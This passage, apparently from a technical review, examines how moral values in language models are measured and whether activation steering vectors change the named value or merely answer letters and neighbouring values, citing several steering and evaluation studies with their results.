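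They also told seven models to adopt personas, such as an elderly or a right-wing person, and compared the resulting shifts with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement in direction averaged 0.60 for the 40-item questionnaire and −0.03 for the everyday replies. Relative to the spread of the scores, the shifts on the questionnaire were also more than three times as large as the differences between real groups. Anyone who looked only at the questionnaire would conclude that the persona had caused a large change in the model's values in a realistic direction.

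### Scores that have to add up

Comparison items remove the effect of a general change in leniency, but they measure each foundation only relative to the others. Suppose each foundation's score is its average margin against the other foundations. A gain for one foundation in a comparison is an equal loss for the other, so the scores always sum to zero. If steering lowers a model's concern for authority by 1 nat and changes nothing else, then with five foundations the authority score falls by 1 and each of the other four rises by 0.25. A reader could mistake these rises for a small gain in concern for care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

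Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They show a respondent's priorities relative to one another but not how strongly the respondent holds any of them. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) warns that ipsative scores don't support comparisons between respondents, and a model before and after steering is in effect two respondents. The constraint also produces artificial correlations. When five such scores have equal variances, their average correlation across respondents must be −0.25, however the traits themselves are correlated.

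Zheng and colleagues' rankings also show only relative priorities. The researchers convert each ranking of 140 statements into nine columns, scored from −4 to +4. The top column holds only eight statements, so a model can't promote one to it without demoting another. This suits a study that compares priorities between models and 35 people, but it can't show that a model has come to care more about everything.

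Thurstonian item response models can sometimes recover the missing levels. They build on Thurstone's idea that each option has an internal appeal that varies from moment to moment, and that the respondent picks whichever is higher. If statement i reflects trait A and statement k reflects trait B,

appeal of i = mᵢ + λᵢA + error

appeal of k = mₖ + λₖB + error

Here m is the statement's general appeal and λ is its loading. The probability of choosing i depends on the difference between the two appeals. If both loadings are 1, the choice depends on A − B, so raising both traits by the same amount changes nothing. If k is a reversed statement with a loading of −1, the choice depends on A + B. A questionnaire with both kinds of pair gives the sum and the difference, so we can solve for A and B separately. Pairs with unequal loadings can also help.

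Reversed statements tend to sound worse, so respondents can pick the more flattering answer without considering the trait. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (February 2026) therefore matched the two sides of each of its 30 pairs for desirability and had models rate how strongly they preferred one side on a seven-point scale.

Moral vignettes are a poor fit for this method because they all describe violations. Their loadings therefore have the same sign, and comparisons between them mostly reveal differences. A study could instead compare each foundation with acts that steering should leave alone, such as the 16 controls that only break a convention. In the example above, only the authority score would then fall. This works only if steering doesn't change the model's view of the controls, so a study should check that the model still ranks them the same way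 against one another.

### Principles and particular acts

The choice of items also affects what researchers find in people. On the usual questionnaire, American liberals and conservatives seem to have quite different moral priorities. Blumenau and Lauderdale instead showed 3,973 people in the UK and the US pairs of vignettes and asked which act was worse, with ties allowed. They estimated how bad people on the left and on the right considered each of 74 acts. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.94 in the UK and 0.91 in the US. For strong liberals and strong conservatives in the US, the correlation was still 0.82.

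To test whether the comparison format explained this agreement, they gave another 2,321 Americans pairs of items from the questionnaire itself. The correlation between left and right dropped to 0.37, and the correlation between the two extremes dropped to 0.05, although with wide margins of error. Both experiments used comparisons, so the main difference is that one asked about abstract principles and the other about particular acts. Conservatives rate authority as more important than liberals do, but both groups consider cheating worse than most acts of disrespect.

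The rating format may matter as well. When Clifford and colleagues had people rate the same kind of vignettes one at a time, sanctity ratings were strongly related to ideology, but Blumenau and Lauderdale found no such relationship. However, Clifford and colleagues surveyed an unrepresentative sample of 416 adults under 41, so the format is only one possible explanation for the difference.

These results suggest that a vignette test is less sensitive to differences in values than its foundation labels imply. The foundation accounted for only 38% of the variation in severity in the UK and 31% in the US, and most of the rest came from the particular act. Two models could hold different principles and still have almost the same profile of margins, so a high correlation between a model's profiles before and after steering would not show that its values stayed the same.

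Differences between human groups could also help show how large a steering shift is. Blumenau and Lauderdale's severity estimates are in log-odds, like logit margins, but the units are not equivalent, because the human estimates depend on how much people disagree with one another and a model's margin depends on how confident the model is. It would be safer to express both the shift and the group differences as fractions of the spread between mild and severe acts.

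### Whether the choices form a coherent set

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that large models' forced choices show they have values in a meaningful sense. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, ranging from receiving a coffee mug to AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair 20 times, 10 times in each order. They fitted a Thurstonian model in which every outcome has an average utility and a variance. This version of the model places outcomes on a single scale and doesn't estimate traits such as care or loyalty.

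The fitted utilities predicted 92% of GPT-4o's preferences on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50% for a simulated model that chose at random. Accuracy rose with a model's score on a general knowledge test, and fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function can fit a fixed set of choices without capturing values that extend to new cases. They took outcomes from the same set and wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, steadily increasing the feature that makes the outcome good or bad. After checks by people and another model, 100 ladders remained. Each model chose between every version and each of 30 fixed statements, which gave one curve per ladder and statement, or 3,000 per model. A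 curve passes if the model never becomes less likely to choose the outcome as the outcome improves.

On average, 59.5% of the curves passed across 16 model configurations. The models could rank the steps of the ladders, since they picked the better of two steps 97% of the time when comparing them directly. Larger models did not reliably have higher pass rates. Without reasoning, the pass rate was 25% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54% for Mini and 41% for the full model. Reasoning raised these rates to 58%, 74% and 59%.

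The two findings are less opposed than they seem. A curve passes only if all six steps keep their order, so if each step did so independently with a probability of 92%, only 61% of curves would pass. In Ajayi and colleagues' study, a curve that never falls also fitted the models' choices closely, with an average R² of 0.93, which means the models followed the general direction of the ladders well. Large models' preferences thus seem orderly when the differences are big but unreliable when they are small.

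The pass rate is also a flawed measure of coherence because a model that rejects all seven versions every time produces a flat line, which passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate (80%), but its average curves were nearly flat, and it had the smallest share of curves with a statistically detectable upward trend (58%). In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the pass rate and lowered the share of curves with a detectable trend. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from more decisive choices. Reasoning also made choices more decisive in Huang's study.

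Models scored directly from their probabilities have the opposite problem. The base version of GLM-4.5, the only model that Ajayi and colleagues scored this way, passed 10% of the time, although its curves were among the closest to a steady rise. Exact probabilities rarely tie, so a tiny dip counts as a failure. A logit test should instead report how steeply the margin rises along a ladder and how large the reversals are. If the margin rises with severity before steering but not afterwards, the score has stopped tracking the acts, regardless of how its average changed.

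Coherence also varied by subject. Without reasoning, the models passed on 68% of the curves about saving lives and species, but on only 40% of those about religion and 38% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreement in their training data. Sanctity and liberty vignettes overlap with religion and personal freedom, so their margins may be less orderly than those for care even before anyone steers the model.

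## Whether steering moves the judgment or the answer letter

Counterbalancing removes a letter bias that a model already has, but a steering vector can add a new one. Suppose a researcher builds a vector from multiple-choice questions in which A always means taboo, B normal and C expected. If adding the vector raises the score of C, the model may now judge the behaviour to be more expected, or it may just be more inclined to answer "C". The researcher can't tell which from the original questions, because both changes would produce the same scores.

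Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, separated the two explanations by freezing a vector and then reassigning the letters.

### One vector, six letterings

Gao and colleagues' main test uses NormBank, a collection of everyday behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef. Each prompt describes a scenario, lists the three lettered options and ends with "Answer:". To build a taboo-to-expected vector, they took the model's activation at the end of the prompt for the expected scenario, subtracted the activation for the taboo one, and averaged the differences over up to 2,048 pairs. They built taboo-to-normal and normal-to-expected vectors the same way.

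Both prompts in a pair list the same options with the same letters, but the chef's scenario leads toward the answer "C" and the engineer's toward "A". The activation just before the answer can reflect the upcoming letter as well as the judgment, so the vector may contain both.

At test time, only the lettering changed. Suppose A now means expected, B taboo and C normal. For the taboo-to-expected vector, there are two effects to measure:

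- The meaning effect is the change in the score of the option that now means expected, minus the change for the one that now means taboo. Here that is A minus B.
- The letter effect is the change for the letter that used to mean expected, minus the change for the letter that used to mean taboo. That is always C minus A.

In this invented example, one vector acts only on letters and the other only on meanings:

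| | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C | Meaning effect | Letter effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lettering, either vector | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 | +4 |
| New lettering, letter vector | −2 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| New lettering, meaning vector | +2 | −2 | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Gao and colleagues ran all six letterings on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of the same length. These are the results in nats, averaged over the models and the three kinds of vector:

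| Meanings of A, B and C | Meaning effect | Letter effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 2.18 | 4.13 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 0.56 | 3.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 0.02 | 3.19 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | −0.33 | 3.00 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | −0.97 | 3.07 |

The letter effect was larger under every reassignment. Averaging over all six letterings roughly separates the two effects, because each letter stands for the target meaning as often as for the opposing one. A pure push toward a letter therefore cancels out of the average meaning effect, and a pure push toward a meaning cancels out of the average letter effect. The averages are 1.0 nats for meaning and 3.6 for letters, which sum to almost exactly the original 4.63. If the two pushes simply add, more than three quarters of the apparent change in judgment was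 a preference for a letter.

Confusion about the new letterings does not seem to fully explain the letter effect. The models' unsteered accuracy was low, averaging between 47% and 51% depending on the model, but it stayed above the 33% expected from guessing under every lettering. The letter effect also remained larger when counting only the pairs that a model classified correctly under all six letterings.

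### Letter or place in the list

In these tests A always came first and C last, so a pull toward "C" could be a pull toward the third row. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the six assignments of meanings with six row orders and three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), for 108 conditions. They called a label's place in its set its index, so C, Z and 3 have the same index.

Take a prompt that lists Z (normal), X (expected) and Y (taboo), in that order, and the same taboo-to-expected vector. If the vector follows meaning, X gains on Y. If it follows the index, Z gains on X. If it follows the row, Y gains on Z, because Y is now in the third row and Z in the first. The average effects in nats were:

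| Model | Meaning | Index | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

These averages exclude 10 of the 72 combinations of model, assignment and label set because the unsteered model could not reliably match each label to its meaning. Including them did not change the order of the effects in any model.

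The index mattered more than the row in all four models, though Qwen also had a sizeable row effect. Qwen was the only model in which meaning came out ahead. The index effect was strongest with the original letters. In Mistral, it fell from 4.7 nats with A/B/C to 1.0 with X/Y/Z and 0.3 with 1/2/3. Most of the preference is therefore tied to the printed letters, and a weaker part carries over to other labels.

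### Where in the model the preference arises

Gao and colleagues repeated the five reassignments with vectors from four depths, all rescaled to the same length. They measured these effects as differences in choice probability, so the numbers aren't comparable with the nats above:

| Depth in the model | Letter effect | Letter effect minus meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.065 | −0.061 |
| 62.5% | 0.130 | +0.098 |
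| 75% | 0.215 | +0.236 |
| 87.5% | 0.160 | +0.208 |

Steering halfway through the model still moved the judgment more than the answer letter on average. Steering three quarters of the way through, the depth used in the main test, moved the letter more in all four models. This makes sense if later layers turn a judgment into a particular answer token.

Where Gao and colleagues took the activations in the prompt mattered even more. When they took them at the end of the scenario, before the question and the options, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004. They added the earlier and later vectors at the same place, just before the answer, and rescaling the earlier one did not restore the effect. However, the earlier vector's meaning effect was also close to zero, at 0.007, so it was not useful for steering the judgment.

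They then looked for the part of the steering vector responsible for the letter effect. For each model, they calculated which small changes to the activation most affect the gaps between the letters' logits, and summarised these changes in 4 to 16 directions, out of the thousands that an activation has. The part of the steering vector along those directions made up 15.4% of its squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect. The rest of the vector, which made up 84.6% of the squared length, kept 1.0% of the effect.

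Some of this is true by construction, since the researchers chose the directions for their influence on the letters. The split also shows that most of the steering vector, measured by length, has almost no influence on the letter preference. Random vectors confined to the same few directions disturbed the answer probabilities nearly as much overall but had a letter effect of only 0.009, so the steering vector's particular direction matters too. Deleting the letter-sensitive part reduced the meaning effect from 0.018 to 0.006, so it doesn't leave a cleaner moral vector.

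### Where meaning came out ahead

When Gao and colleagues repeated the test on Social Chemistry 101, however, the meaning effect averaged over the four models was positive and larger than the letter effect under all five reassignments. Social Chemistry 101 is a collection of everyday actions that people have labelled bad, OK or good, and it is closer to moral vignettes than NormBank is.

Factors other than the dataset could also explain the difference. For Llama, Mistral and Gemma, this test used vectors from near the middle of the model, where steering also moved the meaning more than the letter on NormBank. It also used a higher steering strength, and its pairs compared different actions instead of one behaviour in two contexts. Running Social Chemistry at three quarters of the model's depth would help show whether the task or the layer caused the difference.

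MNLI, a dataset with no moral content, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On this task, the letter effect was larger than the meaning effect on average. It was larger under all five reassignments in Gemma, Llama and Mistral, while the meaning effect was larger under all five in Qwen. Qwen was often the most accurate model, but accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, because Gemma was also fairly accurate and leaned most strongly toward letters.

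Steering also moved the answer letter more than the judgment in Qwen at three quarters of the model's depth, on NormBank with only the letters A, B and C and with effects measured in probabilities. The pattern also appeared with a method other than CAA. On NormBank, steering selected attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, moved the letter more than the judgment in the three models where this method had raised the target's score in preliminary tests.

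Which effect is larger therefore depends on the model, the task and probably the layer. It has to be measured for each vector, and a good result on one dataset is only weak evidence of a good result on another.

### Balancing the letters when building a vector

Vectors from multiple-choice prompts are the most exposed, especially when they follow the usual CAA recipe. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and options, and differ only in the answer letter at the end. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) still uses this set-up and reads the activations at the answer token itself. Let d be the part of the difference that comes from the meaning, and e the difference between answering A and answering B. If the target answer has the letter A in a fraction f of the pairs, the average difference is

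vector = d + (2f − 1) · e

If the target answer is always A, f is 1 and the vector contains the whole letter difference. The letter term disappears if the target is A in half the examples. *Curveball Steering* (2026) includes this precaution as an instruction to make the matching answer A or B at random when generating examples.

Gao and colleagues tested the same idea by building a vector under each of the six letterings, averaging the six and rescaling the result to the original length. Over the 108 conditions, the index effect exceeded the meaning effect by an average of 0.58 nats with the original vector. With the averaged vector, the meaning effect was larger by 0.96 nats. All four models shifted toward meaning, although the index effect was still slightly larger in Mistral.

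On the usual test, with the original lettering, the balanced vector had a smaller effect than the ordinary vector, 1.26 nats against 4.62. But when the models had to complete the answer with the words taboo, normal or expected, the balanced vector had the larger effect, 3.91 against 2.85. A researcher who picks the vector with the larger gain under the original lettering would therefore pick the wrong one. The word-completion test is somewhat biased toward the balanced vector, because it uses the same six assignments of meanings that were used to build it.

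Gao and colleagues checked how often a model rated the more acceptable of two contexts higher, such as the chef's over the engineer's. Compared with random vectors, neither the ordinary nor the balanced vector improved this rate on average in any answer format. Both act more like a general push toward "expected" than an improvement in the model's judgment of what a situation calls for.

Balancing the letters in the training pairs also doesn't guarantee that steering will affect every letter equally. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised the letters when they built vectors for 40 datasets. Depending on the dataset, a model could still be easier to steer when the target answer was A than when it was B, or the reverse. Across the datasets, steering toward "Yes" also tended to be easier than steering toward "No". Correcting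 for the unsteered model's letter bias can't remove a bias in how much steering moves the scores, so the researcher has to balance the letters in the test as well.

### Vectors from personas and plain text

A vector built from persona instructions or plain text can't contain a link between C and "expected", because its source texts have no lettered options. Gao and colleagues' result is therefore not direct evidence against such a vector. The vector could still encode some other incidental feature of its source texts, or shift the probabilities of the answer labels for reasons unrelated to the trait.

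Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared sources for vectors meant to produce behaviours such as an emoji-heavy style or refusals. They judged success by what the models wrote in reply to ordinary questions. Vectors taken from the end of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, before any reply, succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with about 20% for vectors taken from replies that displayed it. The better place to read a persona vector is thus just before the answer, where Gao and colleagues also found the letter preference. In an open conversation the next token is an ordinary word rather than an answer letter, so the comparable risk is a preference for certain ways of starting a reply.

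Contrasting texts can also differ in length, syntax, shared words, answer format and the framing of the task, as *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes. If the care vignettes behind a vector mention more children than the authority vignettes do, the vector may partly encode children. Building a vector from the text of the answers instead of their letters doesn't guarantee that it captures the intended contrast either. The vector from Yu and colleagues that strengthened whichever answer the model already preferred came from contrasts between correct and wrong answers. When they built vectors the same way from questions on which the model preferred the wrong answers, these pointed in nearly the opposite direction in a two-dimensional projection.

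There is also some evidence that a vector built without lettered options can shift a model's preference between fixed labels. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built vectors from lists of word pairs, such as English words with their Spanish translations. They then used two arbitrary labels, either of which could stand for the correct answer. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of the pairs and Llama on 70%. If steering had strengthened the correct answer itself, its effect on the labels would have reversed when the labels swapped roles. Instead, part of the effect stayed with the same printed label, and the part that followed the assignment was slightly negative in both models, meaning it favoured the wrong answer.

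In the two settings that Shih and colleagues studied most closely, the steering vectors were unusually strong: 26 and 77 times as long as the change that a correct prompt normally produces in the activation. A weaker persona vector might work better, but this is easy to test with reassigned labels, so there is little reason to assume it.

### Which controls to run

The most direct control is to swap the labels on the same items while keeping the vector, layer and strength fixed. As with answer order, averaging the shifts from the two versions cancels any push toward a letter, including one from the vector itself, if the push is equally strong in both. The two frames in tinymfv cancel a push toward "true" or "false" in the same way.

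To test whether the result depends on answer labels, researchers can have the model complete the answer in words, use made-up codewords or reply freely. Codewords are informative only if the unsteered model can decode them, and two Llama-2 models failed that check in Gao and colleagues' study. Researchers can separately test whether the steering effect carries over to new subjects. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) found that sycophancy vectors usually still worked in the intended direction when moved between political questions and questions about language technology. But among the settings that had worked on their original subject, the typical one kept less than half of its effect on the new subject.

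Raj also ran three kinds of control vector in 109 settings, covering four models and seven behaviours. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12 percentage points on average, while the effects of all the controls were close to zero. Each control rules out something different:

- A random vector of the same length shows whether any push of that size would have worked.
- A label-shuffled vector comes from the same examples, but with the two sides of each pair swapped at random. It shows whether the examples and the procedure would have produced the effect without the contrast.
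- The third kind is a random vector scaled to change the model's next-token predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does. This is a stricter comparison, because a random vector of the same length may point mostly in directions that barely affect the output.

None of these controls rules out a letter preference. Gao and colleagues measured a shift of 4.63 nats after subtracting the effects of random vectors of the same length, but most of that shift still followed the letter. Shuffling the pairs doesn't separate letter from meaning either, because if the two always go together, shuffling removes both.

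Comparing a vector only with random ones can also make it look more specific than it is. Shih and colleagues tested a vector for changing English verbs from present to past tense in Qwen against others of the same length. It produced 54% of the effect of a reference intervention, while a random vector produced 18% and a vector for a different task produced 67%. In Llama, a translation vector produced 82%, and no comparison vector exceeded 9%. In a moral test, the equivalent check for a care vector is to steer with an authority or fairness vector of the same length and see whether the care score rises just as much.

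## Whether steering moves the named value or its neighbours

Even when a steering vector changes a model's judgment, and not just its choice of letter, it may not change the intended judgment. An authority vector may make a model more lenient only about disobedience, or about everything. A study that scores only authority can't detect off-target shift, which is movement on values the intervention was supposed to leave unchanged.

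### Foundation vectors in 14 models

The broadest evidence that foundation vectors work comes from Yu and colleagues, who steered seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions toward and away from care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They built the vectors from vignettes but measured the effect on a newer version of the moral foundations questionnaire, which uses ratings from 1 to 5. They converted the logits of the five digits into probabilities and calculated the expected rating, so a model that assigns 70% to 4 and 30% to 5 scores 4.3.

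Activation vectors vary in length between models, so the team set the steering strength as a fraction of the usual length, from −0.2 to +0.2. At each layer they fitted a straight line to the change in score over seven strengths, then kept the layer with the steepest upward slope among those where the line fitted well. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, at least one layer had an upward slope and an R² of 0.9 or more. Steering within this range lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

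A tiny effect can follow a straight line as closely as a large one, because small pushes usually change logits smoothly. In the base version of Mistral-7B, the slope was 0.13, so the strongest setting moved the score by less than 0.03 points on a five-point scale. In the instruction-tuned version, the slope was 2.62, and the strongest setting moved the score by about half a point. Instruction tuning also made Llama-3.1-8B easier to steer, but it made the four Qwen models two to four times harder to steer.

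The foundations also responded unequally. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score rose per unit of added vector by 0.239 for care, 0.191 for fairness, 0.187 for sanctity, 0.081 for loyalty and 0.041 for authority. Yu and colleagues shifted loyalty and authority more clearly with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many rarely active features. They steered with the ten features that best matched each foundation vector. This gave a steeper slope than the original vector in 17 of 20 cases, but lowered this Llama model's score on the knowledge test by about 3.4 points.

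But for each vector, they report only the score of the matching foundation. If a care vector made a model rate every statement higher, the care score would rise too. Their own analysis of Reddit posts gives a reason to expect that steering one foundation will also shift others. They measured how far apart posts about two foundations lie along the direction meant to separate them. Posts about loyalty and authority were at most 0.27 standard deviations apart in all 14 models, and 0.06 apart in one. It may be hard to build a loyalty vector for such models that doesn't also change their authority scores.

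### Transfer to Schwartz values and politics

Yu and colleagues also built a vector that runs from authority to care and tested it on a questionnaire about Schwartz's values and on one question about political views. They predicted that steering toward care would raise universalism and benevolence, lower tradition and conformity, and make the model describe itself as more liberal.

Across 14 models, steering moved the six value scores in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases. Two of the six scores are composites that overlap with the others, so it is safer to count only the four separate values, which moved as predicted in 43 of 56 cases. The political question moved as predicted in only four models. Four models matched all seven predictions, and the base version of Mistral-7B matched none. Some effects with the correct sign were negligible. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, no slope exceeded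 0.023, so even the strongest steering moved a score by less than 0.005 points.

The transfer is still good evidence that steering changes more than an answering habit. The team subtracted each model's average rating from its value scores, which cancels any general shift toward high ratings. But the subtraction also makes the scores relative to one another, so a rise in benevolence can make conformity appear to fall. With a care-minus-authority vector, researchers also can't tell whether care went up or authority went down. The results support a broad axis from caring for others to keeping order in many of the models, but they don't establish that a researcher can adjust one foundation at a time.

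### Testing a vector against its competitor

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested whether a steering vector controls the value it is named after. They chose Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and a rival theory, act utilitarianism, which judges an act by the welfare it produces. Because the two theories often recommend the same act for different reasons, they scored the reasons.

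Xu and Sun steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. To build the Kantian vector, they took a model's activation after an instruction that defined Kantian ethics and asked the model to apply it, then subtracted its activation after a neutral instruction to give a decision and the reasons for it. They built the utilitarian vector the same way from the same dilemmas. The steered models then answered new dilemmas in free text, and a larger model rated every reply for both theories on whether it used the theory's standard, applied it to the situation and based its conclusion on it. Each criterion was worth 0, 1 or 2 points, and Xu and Sun divided each theory's total by six to get a score from 0 to 1.

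Their main measure compares the two vectors on the same score:

Kantian specificity = Kantian score with the Kantian vector − Kantian score with the utilitarian vector

They computed the utilitarian version the same way and averaged the two. A result near zero could reflect too little data, so they ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference as large as a margin chosen in advance. The margin was 1/12 (about 0.083), or half of one rating point. They tried three ways of computing the vector, each at two strengths, for a total of six configurations per model.

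| Model | Specificity of prompting | Highest upper bound for any steering configuration | Pairs of vectors that gave identical replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74–0.80 | 0.05 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.90–0.93 | 0.03 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.98 | 0.02 | 31% |

Asking for one theory in the prompt raised that theory's score and lowered the other theory's. The steering vectors moved both scores alike, and all 18 configurations fell below the margin. The last column gives the share of cases in which the Kantian and utilitarian vectors, at the higher of the two strengths, produced word-for-word identical replies. Identical replies have a specificity of zero, so those pairs don't need a judge.

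In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo recommended following the policy, and its reply scored 0.83 for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. When OLMo was instructed to apply Kantian ethics, its reply scored 1.00 for Kantian reasoning and 0 for utilitarian. With either steering vector, OLMo gave nearly the same reply as without steering, about fairness and due process, and the scores did not change.

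That example also points to a weakness in the main test. The vectors did very little at these strengths, which partly explains why their results agree. Xu and Sun therefore repeated the test with each vector at its natural length, meaning the length of the average difference between the two activations, and at twice that length. Only OLMo reached the margin. Its best result from this kind of vector at a single layer was 0.14, far below what prompting achieved, and the quality of its replies fell. Even then, both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one by more.

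A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, put every tested configuration in the same class as the first judge did, but the judges' Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34. In two models, the judges disagreed about whether the vectors raised or lowered the utilitarian score. The evidence that the two vectors have about the same effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for what that effect is.

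### What the two vectors have in common

Any two vectors can be written as a shared part s and a difference d:

Kantian vector = s + d

utilitarian vector = s − d

If the vectors are equally long and the cosine of the angle between them is c, then d, the part that distinguishes Kant from utilitarianism, makes up (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length. The cosines were between 0.85 and 0.90, so d accounts for only 5 to 8%. The rest points in much the same direction as the vector for a generic instruction to apply some unnamed ethical framework. This makes sense because Xu and Sun built the vectors from framework prompts that both ask for a theory and a neutral prompt that doesn't.

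The same method worked for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. Those vectors had cosines of only 0.2 to 0.5, and at twice their natural length they reached a specificity of 0.22 to 0.28. The test can therefore detect a specific vector.

Discarding s and steering with d alone helps somewhat. At its natural length, d recovered about a tenth of the separation that prompting produced, which was no more than a random vector of the same length as the framework vectors recovered. Steering more strongly with d recovered between a quarter and four tenths of the separation before quality fell too far.

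In a further experiment, Xu and Sun replaced the model's internal state at the end of the neutral prompt, at every layer, with its state after the framework instruction. This necessarily reproduced the prompted model's next-token probabilities, so a logit test at that position would have shown the full effect of prompting. But the replies the model then wrote showed at most a tenth of that effect, probably because a prompted model refers back to the words of the instruction as it writes.

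### Why random vectors miss the problem

Studies usually compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. Suppose that a Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.30 because it encourages ethical reasoning in general, and by another 0.02 because it is Kantian. These numbers are invented:

| Vector | General effect | Specific effect | Change in Kantian score |
|---|---|---|---|
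| Kantian | +0.30 | +0.02 | +0.32 |
| Utilitarian | +0.30 | −0.02 | +0.28 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Kantian vector beats the utilitarian vector by only 0.04, although its 0.32 lead over the random vector looks like a clear success. A random vector doesn't encourage ethical reasoning, so subtracting its effect doesn't remove the general effect of encouraging such reasoning.

The comparison assumes that the general effect is equally strong in both vectors. If it is stronger in the Kantian one, Kantian specificity will be too high and utilitarian specificity too low. Xu and Sun therefore report the average of the two, where these errors partly cancel. For example, suppose the general effect has a strength of 1.2 in the Kantian vector and 1.0 in the utilitarian one, and each unit of strength raises the Kantian score by 0.3 and the utilitarian score by 0.2. Kantian specificity is then 0.06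 too high and utilitarian specificity 0.04 too low, but the average is only 0.01 too high.

The test carries over easily to comparison items. Give the model pairs of acts in which one violates care and the other authority, and define the margin as care minus authority. Then

average specificity = (margin shift with the care vector − margin shift with the authority vector) / 2

A general change in severity cancels within each margin, and a preference for care that both vectors produce cancels between the margins. The result is in nats, so the 1/12 margin doesn't apply, and a researcher would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter.

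### Lowering authority on tinymfv items

An informal comparison of steering methods, posted as a forum comment, shows a similar pattern on tinymfv items. The aim was to lower authority ratings while leaving care alone. These are some of the margin shifts:

| Method | Authority | Care | Care shift as a share of authority shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered prompt | −2.98 | −1.64 | 55% |
| Mean-difference steering | −1.93 | −1.72 | 89% |
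| Directional ablation | −1.94 | −1.80 | 93% |
| Weight steering | −0.89 | −0.49 | 55% |

Mean-difference steering is the standard kind of steering. Directional ablation removes a direction from the activations, and weight steering changes the weights. In all 12 methods that edited activations, care fell 84 to 97% as much as authority did. Most of these methods would look successful if only the authority results were reported.

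The simplest explanation is that steering made the model less inclined to call anything wrong. The authority labels in tinymfv are weak, so some of the care shift could come from misclassified vignettes, but mislabelling would have to be nearly total to produce a ratio of 89%. For mean-difference steering, the shifts had standard deviations of about 1.1. If that is the spread across vignettes, and there are 17 authority and 32 care items as in the classic set, the gap of 0.21 nats between the two foundations has a standard error of about 0.33. That gap would be consistent with steering having no specific effect on authority. The prompt's gap of 1.34 nats is about four standard errors.

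These figures are only modest evidence, and the author called the experiment anecdotal. The new weight-steering run used a 0.6-billion-parameter model, while the results for the other methods came from an earlier run on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Weight steering was also allowed to change the model less, so its ranking against the other methods means little. The comparison between the prompt and mean-difference steering is more reliable because both belong to the earlier run, but even the prompt shifted care more than half as much as it shifted authority.

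### Prompts and a loyalty vector in Norwegian

Andersen and Dichas also compared prompting with activation steering on the Norwegian questionnaire, where each foundation scores from 6 to 36. They wrote one persona who cares most about protecting individuals and another who values loyalty, institutions and tradition. They measured how much higher each persona scored than the other on its own cluster of foundations, then added the two differences. The total was 32.6 points for Gemma 4, 21.9 for Qwen3-14B and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B, or roughly 10 to 16 points per cluster.

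Some of this evidence is close to circular, because the second persona tells the model that respect for institutions and traditions matters most, and the questionnaire then measures authority and tradition. A large shift shows that the model can play a described character. The personas also targeted whole clusters of values, so they can't show whether a prompt can change loyalty without changing authority.

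Andersen and Dichas steered models by taking the difference between the activations for one sentence about loyalty and one about betrayal, and adding it at layer 15. In Gemma 4, steering toward loyalty raised loyalty by 5.7 points, purity (their name for sanctity) by 5.9 and authority by about 8. Steering toward betrayal should have lowered loyalty, but raised it by 1.0 point.

The two runs can be combined to separate a push that reverses with the vector from a change that happens in both directions. Half the difference between the two steered scores gives the push:

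| Foundation | Unsteered | Toward loyalty | Toward betrayal | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 34.7 | 27.0 | 29.9 | −1.45 |
| Fairness | 34.7 | 26.9 | 29.7 | −1.40 |
| Loyalty | 24.2 | 29.9 | 25.2 | +2.35 |
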